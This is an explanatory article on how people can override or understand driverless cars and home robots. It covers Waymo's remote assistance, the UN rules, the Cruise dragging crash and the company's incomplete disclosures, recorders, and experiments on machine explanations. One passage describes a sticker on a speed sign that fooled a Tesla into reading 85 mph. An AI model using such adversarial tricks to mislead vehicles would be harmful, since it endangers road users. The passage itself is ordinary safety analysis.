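A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, but a rider in the back seat, a company worker in another city or a police officer in the road might want to stop it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States and gives each of these people a different way to intervene.

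A rider can ask the car to pull over by pressing a button on its screen or in the app. The car then looks for somewhere to stop, so the wait depends on the street. The rider can also call a human support agent. Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but the company forbids riders to touch them.

When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can request advice from a remote worker. If a row of cones seems to close a lane but leaves a gap, for example, the worker looks at the camera images and suggests a path through the gap. The software then checks the path and does the driving. This is remote assistance, unlike the teleoperation that 1X has shown with NEO. One reason to leave the driving to the car is delay. If video reaches the worker half a second late, a car at 30 mph has already moved nearly seven metres, and the worker's command still has to travel back.

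A police officer can signal to the car or phone a dedicated line. Once the car has stopped and Waymo has released the controls, the officer can get in and drive it manually. Since July 2026, California law has required driverless cars to have a voice link between emergency workers beside the car and a remote operator. California officials can also order a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must send the order to its cars within two minutes.

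An officer first has to know that nobody is driving. Japan has proposed lamps on the front and rear of the car to show when it is driving itself. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany wanted some outward sign of this, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### When remote workers can't keep up

Remote assistance can fail if too many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat each one as a four-way stop, but some asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and cars sat in junctions, blocking traffic.

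In October 2026 British officials proposed sorting remote support into four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as follows:

- Remote termination disables automated driving until somebody lifts the ban.
- Remote fleet management means watching the cars without driving them.
- Remote assistance gives a car information while it continues to drive itself.
- Remote driving puts a person elsewhere in control of the car's movements.

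The officials also suggested new requirements for what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't come. In San Francisco, cars that could have crossed the junctions slowly and carefully stood still waiting for permission. But if a car goes ahead whenever nobody answers, requiring permission serves no purpose. A sensible rule would depend on why the car requested help. If it was already fairly sure and only needed confirmation, it could proceed after a short wait. If it couldn't tell whether the road ahead was flooded, it should not go ahead.

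### Whether riders should have the wheel

Operators have a good case for keeping riders away from the controls. A rider may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. Even drivers who have agreed to take over need several seconds to do so and longer to steer well, and taxi passengers haven't agreed to drive. The cars also have a good safety record. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury.

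Suppose a driverless taxi makes one dangerous mistake every million miles that an alert rider could correct, and riders grab the wheel needlessly once every 10,000 miles. Over a million miles, that is 100 needless grabs. If one in fifty causes a crash, giving riders the wheel causes two crashes and prevents at most one. If riders grabbed it needlessly only once every 100,000 miles, those grabs would cause 0.2 crashes, and the wheel would be worth having as long as riders caught more than a fifth of the car's mistakes. Nobody knows the true rate of needless grabs, because operators don't let riders take the wheel.

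Regulators have mostly sided with the operators. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UN drafts, gives disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows cars with both manual and self-driving modes to switch between them only at a standstill, so nobody can take over while the car is moving.

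But a rider sometimes knows something the car doesn't. The rider may smell smoke, or realise that the people standing in front of the car mean to rob its passengers. If the car waits for those people to clear the road, it makes the robbery easier. The rider also has a claim to decide when to get out, even if the car is driving safely. In a widely reported case in Arizona, a Waymo car taking Mike Johns to the airport kept circling a car park. Johns called support during the ride, and the support worker had trouble making the car stop.

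That case supports improving the stop control, but it is a poor reason to let Johns drive. A rider who asks to stop needs no driving skill, because the car still steers and chooses where to stop. A mistaken request usually delays the trip by only a few minutes. Operators could offer one control to pull over at the next convenient place and another, for smoke or a medical emergency, to stop as soon as the car can do so without being hit. Both should work without a worker's approval and when the phone network is down.

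### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, both covering cars with a driver on standby and cars with no driver. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, such as Japan, South Korea and those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) has a wider membership, including the United States and China, but it is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

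In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until the end of July 2027.

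Both texts rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account, notes that the draft GTR set no numerical performance requirements. Regulation 157, which covers cars that hand control back to a driver, has many, such as the ten seconds a car must wait for the driver to respond. Under the new rules, a manufacturer can choose a figure that suits its vehicle but must convince an assessor that it is safe. Riders will find it harder to know what to expect, since one company's car may stop much sooner than another's.

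#### A user who asks the system to switch off

The rules cover what happens when a user asks the system to hand over control. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have warned that the wording could be misread as obliging the car to begin a handover whenever anyone asks. If a system needs no standby driver, they want it to begin a handover only if it can detect that the user is available to drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the user then fails to take over in time, the car could go back to driving itself instead of stopping, but it would have to tell the user promptly that it had cancelled the handover, and why.

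That last duty calls for a small, useful explanation. Someone who has just asked for control may believe they have it, and could look away from the screen and start steering a car that isn't responding. Telling them "You are not driving, because your seat is turned round" corrects the mistake. But a handover is no use to someone in the back of a taxi, who needs the car to stop and let them out.

#### The fallback manoeuvre

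When the system can't continue, it must bring the car to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition, normally a stop somewhere reasonably safe. Canada has proposed that the rules list the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as examples of stopping places, and that they require the car to choose one as well as try to reach it.

Where a car stops matters because a stopped car can cause a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group writing the guidance on failed fallbacks removed its text about the chosen stopping place. The group postponed the question of stopped cars that contribute to collisions until the next phase of work, with drafts due by January 2029. In the meantime, manufacturers have to address the problem in their own safety cases.

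#### Instructions from the police

Draft British guidance would require the car to have ways of detecting and responding to a police officer's instructions, whether given by siren, loudspeaker or written sign. Examples of these instructions include pulling over, keeping off a particular road and stopping after a collision. The car need not do all of this itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer could have a remote worker intervene or let the officer drive.

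GlobalAutoRegs reports that another proposal would have limited that flexibility by making the automated system responsible for responding to officers as well as detecting them, and by deleting the examples of remote intervention. Under a July proposal, by contrast, an appropriate response could include switching the system off so that someone or something else can comply.

The disagreement matters most in a disaster. An officer at a wildfire may need forty cars to turn round just as the fire takes out the phone masts. A car that recognises the officer's raised hand but can't respond without a remote worker will sit in the road. It could avoid this if it handled the simplest instructions, such as stopping and turning back, on board, and remote workers could still deal with complicated ones. The guidance can't add duties to the regulation, and UNECE's forum may not vote on it until March 2027,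 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

One crash in San Francisco shows what can go wrong when a driverless car pulls over. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt. The Bolt belonged to Cruise, a taxi company owned mainly by General Motors and then run by Kyle Vogt, who now runs a home robot company. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024.

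The Bolt braked but hit the woman at about 19 mph, and she ended up underneath it. Its software registered a collision but mistook the frontal impact for a side impact. A side camera had her legs in view. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them.

Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was after some collisions and to pull out of traffic after others. The software classified this collision as a kind of side impact that required pulling out. The Bolt stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped beneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

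Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers itself and others. Here the routine worked, but the car was wrong about where the woman was, and pulling over made her injuries worse. A humanoid robot that kneels to stop safely could also hurt someone if it is wrong about where they are.

A designer can reduce this risk by limiting what the car does when its data are unclear. After hitting something it can't identify, the car could stay still until a person has checked the camera images. It would block a lane in the meantime, and another driver might run into it. On a city street at 20 mph that risk is small compared with the risk of dragging someone, but on a motorway the balance may be different. The European regulation describes a similar procedure. After a fallback stop, an operator on board or elsewhere may ask the car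 to creep to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, about half the Bolt's top speed during the dragging, so a person decides whether the car should move at all. The check depends on what the cameras show, and a remote worker in a hurry might also miss a pair of legs at the edge of a picture.

#### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel. That day Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the San Francisco mayor's office. They played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event, and planned to rely on it instead of describing what happened. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out too. To journalists,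 the company stressed the Nissan's role.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators, though readers might discount this because Cruise commissioned the report. The American Justice Department later went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

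By then the company had lost most of its business. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash could cause a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the company later dismissed nine other senior staff and laid off about a quarter of the workforce. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

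The car's records were good enough to explain the crash in detail. Officials had to get that explanation from Cruise, which had a reason to leave out the worst part. A witness could have described the woman being dragged, but only Cruise could show that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. The penalties give other companies a reason to be more open, but they came a year or more after the crash. A regulator deciding the next morning whether the cars may stay on the road needs the record immediately.

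### Testing a fix from outside

Waymo's trouble with school buses came to light differently, because people outside the company held much of the evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, since children may be crossing. In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving round such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, the school district's buses carry cameras that record passing cars. By late November the district had counted at least 19 Waymo cars passing its buses illegally since the school year began.

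Waymo changed its software and in December filed a recall, which for a driverless fleet means sending an update to every car. But the district reported that five of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked.

When a company announces a fix, it is in effect explaining what went wrong. Outsiders can test that explanation without seeing the code by counting later incidents. Austin had 19 incidents in about 13 weeks, or roughly one and a half a week. If the update had changed nothing, there would still be about a 5% chance of two weeks without an incident, and about a 0.3% chance of four. Two weeks without an incident would therefore be encouraging but weak evidence that the update worked, while a month of school term without one would be hard to attribute to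 luck. The count would need adjusting if Waymo had also sent fewer cars past schools.

This method can't show why the cars passed the buses. The software may have failed to recognise the stop sign, or recognised it but wrongly judged that the car was already too far past it. A remote worker may have given a car bad advice. Each fault would need a different repair, and only Waymo's records can show which happened.

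#### How often remote workers step in

Outsiders can't count remote interventions. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned the American companies about their remote staff in 2026 and reported that they would not disclose how often those staff helped the cars. At a Senate hearing in February, Waymo's safety chief Mauricio Peña acknowledged that some of the company's remote workers were in the Philippines.

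It would be useful to know how often driverless taxis request remote help. In 2023, after The New York Times reported that Cruise's workers were intervening every few miles, Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, said that the cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. Operators can fairly object that a raw count misleads, because a car that often requests confirmation may be more cautious than one that rarely does, and a company under pressure to report a low number could make its cars request help less often. Publishing the reasons for the requests, and how many went unanswered, would address much of that objection.

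The UN rules won't settle the matter soon. Their drafters list remote assistance among the subjects the original texts don't address. The reporting template has an entry for times when a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation, but the drafters agreed not to give guidance on filling it in, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the recorders keep

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. The European rules for these recorders, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, exclude the car's location, the driver's identity, and the date and time. This protects the driver's privacy, but the record alone can't show which crash it belongs to or who was in control.

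Regulation 185 and GTR 26 require a further recorder for automated driving. It logs when the system switched on or off, left the conditions it was designed for, or began a fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. It also saves detailed data on the car's motion and sensors when there is a collision or similar trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the recorder must keep camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the trigger.

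The seven seconds recorded after a crash would have mattered in the Cruise case. If the Bolt sped up and slowed down evenly over its 6 metres, with a top speed of 7.7 mph, the dragging lasted about three and a half seconds. With another second or so for the car to brake after the impact, the whole event probably fits in those seven seconds. SAE International's earlier *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommended 5 seconds of data before a crash and up to a quarter of a second from the impact sensors afterwards. A recorder built only to that standard would have stopped before the Bolt began to pull over.

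It is less certain whether an investigator could have seen the woman's legs in the images. The resolution needed was still in dispute the day after the rules were adopted, when engineers discussed it at the Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo session *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026). Higher resolution takes more storage and captures more passers-by without their consent.

The recorder also needs a trigger to save data. If it is triggered only when the car crashes, switches off or begins a fallback, it may keep no pictures of a Waymo car driving past a school bus without touching anyone. The most useful evidence in Austin came from cameras on the buses.

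| Record | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EU rules) | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | Place, date, time and who was in control |
| Recorder for automated driving (UN rules) | Times of switching on, off and falling back; motion data and images around a trigger | Dangerous driving that sets off no trigger |
| Ethical black box (a proposal) | A running log of what the machine sensed and decided | Reasons that the designers did not make the machine log |

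#### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the last of these in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They wanted every robot and autonomous system to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously log the machine's sensor data, its internal state and, where possible, its decisions and the reasons for them. In the Cruise case, the log could have contained an entry such as "side impact, pull over" next to the sensor data that contradicted it.

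Aviation also has independent investigators with the legal power to take the recorder and publish what they find. Without them, even if a car has a black box, its manufacturer still holds the full record and chooses what to disclose, as Cruise did. The UN rules only partly solve this problem. According to Sidley, the draft GTR requires that investigators be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in standard formats, but the manufacturer supplies the information needed to interpret it.

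Logging the reasons for a car's decisions is also harder than it was in 2017. Some newer cars use one neural network to go from camera image to driving decision. Japan has told the UN group that the workings of such systems are hard to see, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. A recorder can store the network's inputs and outputs, but finding out why it made a decision requires examining the network itself.

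IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2022 developed under Winfield's lead, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. It treats these groups separately because a log that helps an engineer is useless to a passenger. For users, a manual is enough to meet level 1. At a higher level, users can ask the machine why it just did something and get a short answer. Above that, they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

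Buyers and regulators can use the standard to specify what they want, but they have to choose the level themselves. A city could require the higher levels for investigators and a modest one for riders. A rider whose taxi has stopped in the middle of a bridge would then get an answer such as "I have stopped because an ambulance is coming". Researchers can test whether hearing this would make the rider calmer or safer.

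## Experiments on whether explanations help people in cars and homes

Researchers mostly measure how explanations make people feel, by asking them after a ride how much they trusted the car or how anxious they were. Fewer experiments test whether an explanation helped people predict what a machine would do, notice its mistakes or intervene in time. A rider who learns why a taxi has stopped on a bridge may feel calmer without being any safer. This matters for override because a parent who trusts a robot more after hearing an explanation may also watch it less closely.

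### Early experiments with talking cars

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before braking, the car told one group what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third group both, and a fourth group nothing.

The messages affected how people drove on only one of six measures. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing the reason alone made no difference compared with hearing no message. Collisions, speeding and missed stop signs didn't differ significantly. Chance alone would produce a difference this large on at least one of six measures about 6% of the time.

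Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave the driving to the car, although the students still had to steer. If so, a badly chosen explanation can be worse than none. Koo and colleagues also report that students who heard both messages felt worst, but if higher scores are better, as they say, the published scores suggest the opposite.

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied the timing of explanations. They took 32 people on four simulated rides in a driverless car. On one ride the car explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another it explained within a second afterwards, and on a third it gave no explanation. On the fourth it explained the action it planned and asked for permission.

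People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explanations afterwards raised trust so little that, averaged over both timings, people trusted the car no more with explanations than without them. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* that "Explanations in and of themselves aren't necessarily good things." Neither timing significantly changed how anxious people felt or how hard they had to think.

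Riders thought the car less intelligent when it asked permission than when it announced its plan. They also gave it lower trust ratings when it asked, though the two rides came out about level when riders ranked all four by trust. These ratings are awkward for designers who want machines to defer to people, and they contrast with the off-switch game, in which a robot gains by asking its owner.

Du and colleagues told people not to take over, so their results can't show whether seven seconds' notice helps anyone intervene. Each ride also had its own events, such as a stopped truck or an approaching police car, and these may explain some of the difference in trust.

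### Failures without a warning

Explanations could be most valuable when a machine makes a mistake and raises no alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, staged six such failures for each of 48 drivers in a simulator. The drivers were supervising a car with assistance, and a display projected onto the road view gave them different information:

- One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected.
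- One group saw a green line along the path it planned to take.
- One group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

During a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run through them. Drivers had about ten seconds to notice after the hazard or a clue to it came into view.

The green line raised trust by about 16 points, and the line and boxes together by about 21, on a scale where drivers' scores ran from 0 to 91. This is worrying, since the car failed six times in a single drive. The boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than the control group did, on a scale where ratings averaged 5.2. Most of that gain was absent among drivers who saw both the boxes and the line, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

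Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures. No display had a significant direct effect on whether they did so or how early. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware, and the drivers who reported more awareness did take over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew the outcome, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is likely to report having been alert.

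The experiment doesn't show that the displays were useless either, because with 12 drivers per display it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It did detect the effect of darkness, which made drivers take over about 0.6 seconds later.

### The altered speed sign

Researchers put a black sticker across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and sped up. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that people would not immediately understand why the car was accelerating, and that mud on a sign could cause the same mistake. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), they propose that the car display a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating". A passenger or backup driver could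 then press an emergency stop button.

The example is a good argument for giving reasons. Acceleration by itself is ambiguous, because a car leaving a town ought to speed up. A passenger given a number that is plainly wrong for the street can tell that the car has made a mistake, and what the mistake is. Investigators could use the same message after a crash.

It is still an argument and not an experiment, and it assumes that the passenger is paying attention, knows roughly what the speed limit should be, and has a control that works quickly, which a Waymo rider may not have. It also assumes that the message accurately reports the reading that caused the car to accelerate.

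Time is also a problem. Suppose the car speeds up by 2 metres per second every second, the message takes three seconds to hear, and the passenger needs another 2.7 seconds to act, the average for drivers taking back control. If the car starts accelerating as it starts speaking, it will be doing about 60 mph when the passenger intervenes. If it speaks seven seconds before accelerating, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues, it will still be doing 35 mph.

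To give that much notice, the car would have to read the sign from 110 metres away or hold its speed for a few seconds after passing it. Holding its speed would usually inconvenience the passenger very little, so it makes sense for the car to explain a large increase in speed beforehand, but not emergency braking, which has to happen immediately.

Designers shouldn't rely on the passenger to catch this mistake. They could have the car check the sign against a map, or prevent it from speeding up by 50 mph because of a single sign. An explanation gives people a chance to catch errors that such checks miss.

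### Wrong explanations and unwanted ones

A car can also drive correctly but give a wrong explanation. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated car handling situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each scene came with three explanations. One was accurate, one was right about what the car was doing but wrong about why, and one was wrong about both.

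Although the driving was identical, wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving. Larger errors reduced both further. This reaction is sensible if the explanations and the driving depend on the same perception system, since a car that reports a cyclist who isn't there may also brake for one. If a separate program writes the explanations, its errors may make people distrust a car that drives well.

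A wrong explanation is more dangerous when it convinces people. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system. The people watching the driving videos did react to the errors, but they saw each scene three times with different explanations and had nothing else to do. A passenger hears an explanation once, perhaps while reading. A foreign visitor who sees "speed limit 85" may well believe it.

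Accurate explanations can also become tiresome. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride in a driverless car in virtual reality. One version of the car spoke as soon as anything happened. A quieter version spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7, and the table gives the talkative car's average first.

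| Event | Passenger's activity | Quieter car | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Using a phone on and off | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Using a phone on and off | Waited 20 seconds | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
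| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited 20 seconds | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Delaying the messages made them less of an interruption without making them significantly less useful. Leaving them out did reduce usefulness, even when passengers could see the pedestrian for themselves. For one passenger, the message was also a way to check the car's perception, because silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

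Both versions of the car gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers rated it as slightly more of an interruption when it came from the quieter version. A half-point difference in these ratings is therefore weak evidence.

Overall trust was the same for both cars, at about 5 out of 7. But people who already trusted automated cars tended to prefer the quieter version, and those who didn't tended to prefer the one that spoke more, which is a reason to let passengers choose. Hamid and colleagues didn't test what passengers understood or give them any decisions to make. Passengers' pupils widened more when the car was silent during the two events they were watching. That may mean they were working harder to follow what was happening, but pupils also respond to light.

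### A robot fetching things from another room

Home robots often work where their owners can't see them. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, asked 30 people to send a wheeled robot to another room for water, crisps or fruit. In one condition, the robot worked without commentary and dealt with its own failures. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the person and reported what the wheeled robot was doing, in speech and on a tablet. If the wheeled robot failed, for instance by missing its grip, Pepper said so and asked whether the robot should try again.

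Twenty-five of the 30 people preferred having the reports, and their ratings of how well they understood the robot rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues didn't quiz them on what the robot was doing, so the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood it. The experiment also can't separate the value of hearing about a failure from the value of being asked what to do about it.

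The reports also led people to spend 85% of the waiting time attending to the task, compared with 16% without Pepper. The average fetch took a little over two minutes, so people gave it nearly two minutes of attention instead of about 26 seconds. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it would be one if the robot were carrying something dangerous. For a bottle of water it looks more like a drawback, because many owners would buy such a robot so that they could think about something else.

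Confirming the request with Pepper added 16 seconds at the start. The total time didn't differ significantly, partly because the fetching happened to go faster in the trials with Pepper, perhaps because the robot needed fewer attempts to grip things. A home robot could instead speak only when it fails or needs a decision. This might keep much of the benefit while taking far less of the user's attention, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

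### Robots that explain their failures

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people took turns with a one-armed robot to fill in the outline of a puzzle. The researchers made the robot fail in three of the six puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on with nothing in it. Afterwards it ignored the failure, gave a vague apology with an invitation to fix anything that needed fixing, or explained exactly what had gone wrong. When it explained a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

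After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it had acknowledged the failure. The exact explanation did no better than the vague apology, even though the robot had also repaired the damage. When the robot froze, neither made a significant difference. The details may have added so little because the person could see each failure, and they would be more useful to an owner in another room.

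Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, LeMasurier and others found that specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements. Nesset and others found that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Lane and others found that robots restored trust better by correcting their own mistakes than by waiting for permission, another result that favours machines that don't ask.

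All these experiments count restored trust as a success, even though the robot's gripper is still faulty after an apology. After a robot has dropped three things, its owner ought to trust it less with glasses. An explanation would help if the owner learned from it which objects to keep away from the robot until somebody repairs it. Researchers could test that by watching what people hand the robot next.

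### Teaching people to predict a robot

Asking people to predict what a robot will do is a stricter test of understanding than asking them for a rating. Narayan (2025) tested 39 people this way in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that appeared online in August 2026. They learned how two simple on-screen robots make trade-offs, such as whether a robot taxi will take a longer route to avoid mud. Everyone first watched examples of correct behaviour. For practice, one group then predicted the robot's route in new layouts, and a second group did the same but also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it, a method that has helped children learn mathematics.

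Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people returned for another one a day or so later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups that explained their reasoning or corrected errors improved a little between the tests while the first group got slightly worse, but with 8 to 12 people in each group, chance could easily have produced the difference. Narayan nevertheless presents it in the abstract as better retention.

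In pilot sessions, people often found a practice question more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, so people's sense of how much they have learned can be unreliable. People who reasoned about the robot's penalties and rewards generally predicted its behavior better than those who copied the examples. An owner might therefore learn more from a rule such as "I go round wet floors unless it takes a minute longer" than from an account of one detour.

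### The case against explaining

Some roboticists compare social robots to video game characters and argue that certain ones are better without explanations. The designers of the strategy game *Civilization V* at first hid the numbers behind rival leaders' attitudes to the player, because players who could see them treated diplomacy as arithmetic. A companion robot also depends on people treating it as a character with its own intentions. A lifelike android, or a robot that prays with churchgoers, would undermine that impression by describing its algorithms.

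The argument also applies to care robots. In early trials of robot coaches for people aged 65 to 75, researchers found that showing users the sensor data could make them less willing to accept the system, perhaps because the data overwhelmed them. A health robot might also keep a patient's spirits up by holding back discouraging results. The roboticists who take this view still put safety first and accept that developers need to understand the machines they build.

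The argument for leaving out detail holds when nobody wants the detail, such as how a storytelling robot's motors work. It is much weaker as a reason to hide things from people who want to know. A game character can't film people in the bathroom or spill hot oil on them, as a home robot could, and a player can always quit. If older people reject a coach after learning what its sensors record, they may not want it to monitor them, and hiding the sensors takes that choice away. A patient deciding whether to have an operation also needs the bad news. A robot can stay in character until somebody asks a question or it is about to do something that could hurt someone.

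None of the experiments clearly shows that an explanation helped someone override a machine at the right moment, and in the simulator with silent failures, two of the three displays raised unwarranted trust in the car. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that money is better spent on sensors. However, most of the experiments gave people nothing to override, so they could not have found this benefit. These results are still a good reason not to count explanations as a safety measure until someone has tested whether they improve safety.

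### When to explain, and how much

A machine should explain before it acts if there is time. The direct evidence for this is about trust, but only an early explanation also lets a person object before the machine acts. In an emergency, the machine should act first. News that needs no response, such as a later arrival time, can wait until the person pauses what they are doing.

An explanation should be short but include the reason. Drivers given the message "Car is braking" drove worse than those given a message that also mentioned the obstacle, which was still only seven words long. A kitchen robot could say "Stopping, child ahead". More information isn't always better, and it wasn't for drivers who saw both boxes and a planned path.

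Explaining every action has little support, because people find it intrusive and can often see the reason for themselves. Explaining only surprising actions suits them better, but the machine has to detect the surprise, and the car that misread the sign treated 85 mph as an ordinary speed limit. The machine should therefore always give its reason before a few risky kinds of action, such as a large increase in speed or picking up a hot pan, even when it has detected nothing unusual.

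None of these experiments tested explanations given on request. Such explanations are easy to justify because they don't interrupt anyone who hasn't asked, and an anxious passenger could hear more than a relaxed one. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, so explanations on request can't replace warnings. A better experiment would let people question the machine and stop it, and would include some failures without an alarm. Researchers could then count how many failures people caught and how often they stopped a machine that was working correctly.

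## Reading the neural network that moves a robot

Suppose an owner asks a home robot to bring a cup of tea to the sofa, but the robot sets the cup down on a side table in the hall and stops. A closed door may have blocked its way, its plan may have left out the last step, or its neural network may have mistaken the side table for the coffee table. The result looks the same in each case, so someone has to look at what the robot's software was doing to find the cause.

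### Robots built from separate modules

Many robots use separate pieces of software, called modules, for planning, navigation and speech. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each module of a home robot its own explainer, a program that answers questions about that module alone. When the owner asks a question, a selector decides which explainer should answer. If the last plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, the selector picks the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

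The navigation explainer gives a language model the navigation software's logs, with repetitive entries removed. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for the request to succeed. The speech explainer covers only one fault, running out of time, and has a fixed sentence for it.

Love and colleagues tested HEXAR on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio flat. They set up 20 situations by placing obstacles, changing settings and inserting bad plans. They used three versions of each situation and asked three questions about each version, which produced 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and merged the answers.

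| Method | Found the real cause | Included something false | Right cause, nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| Every explainer, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

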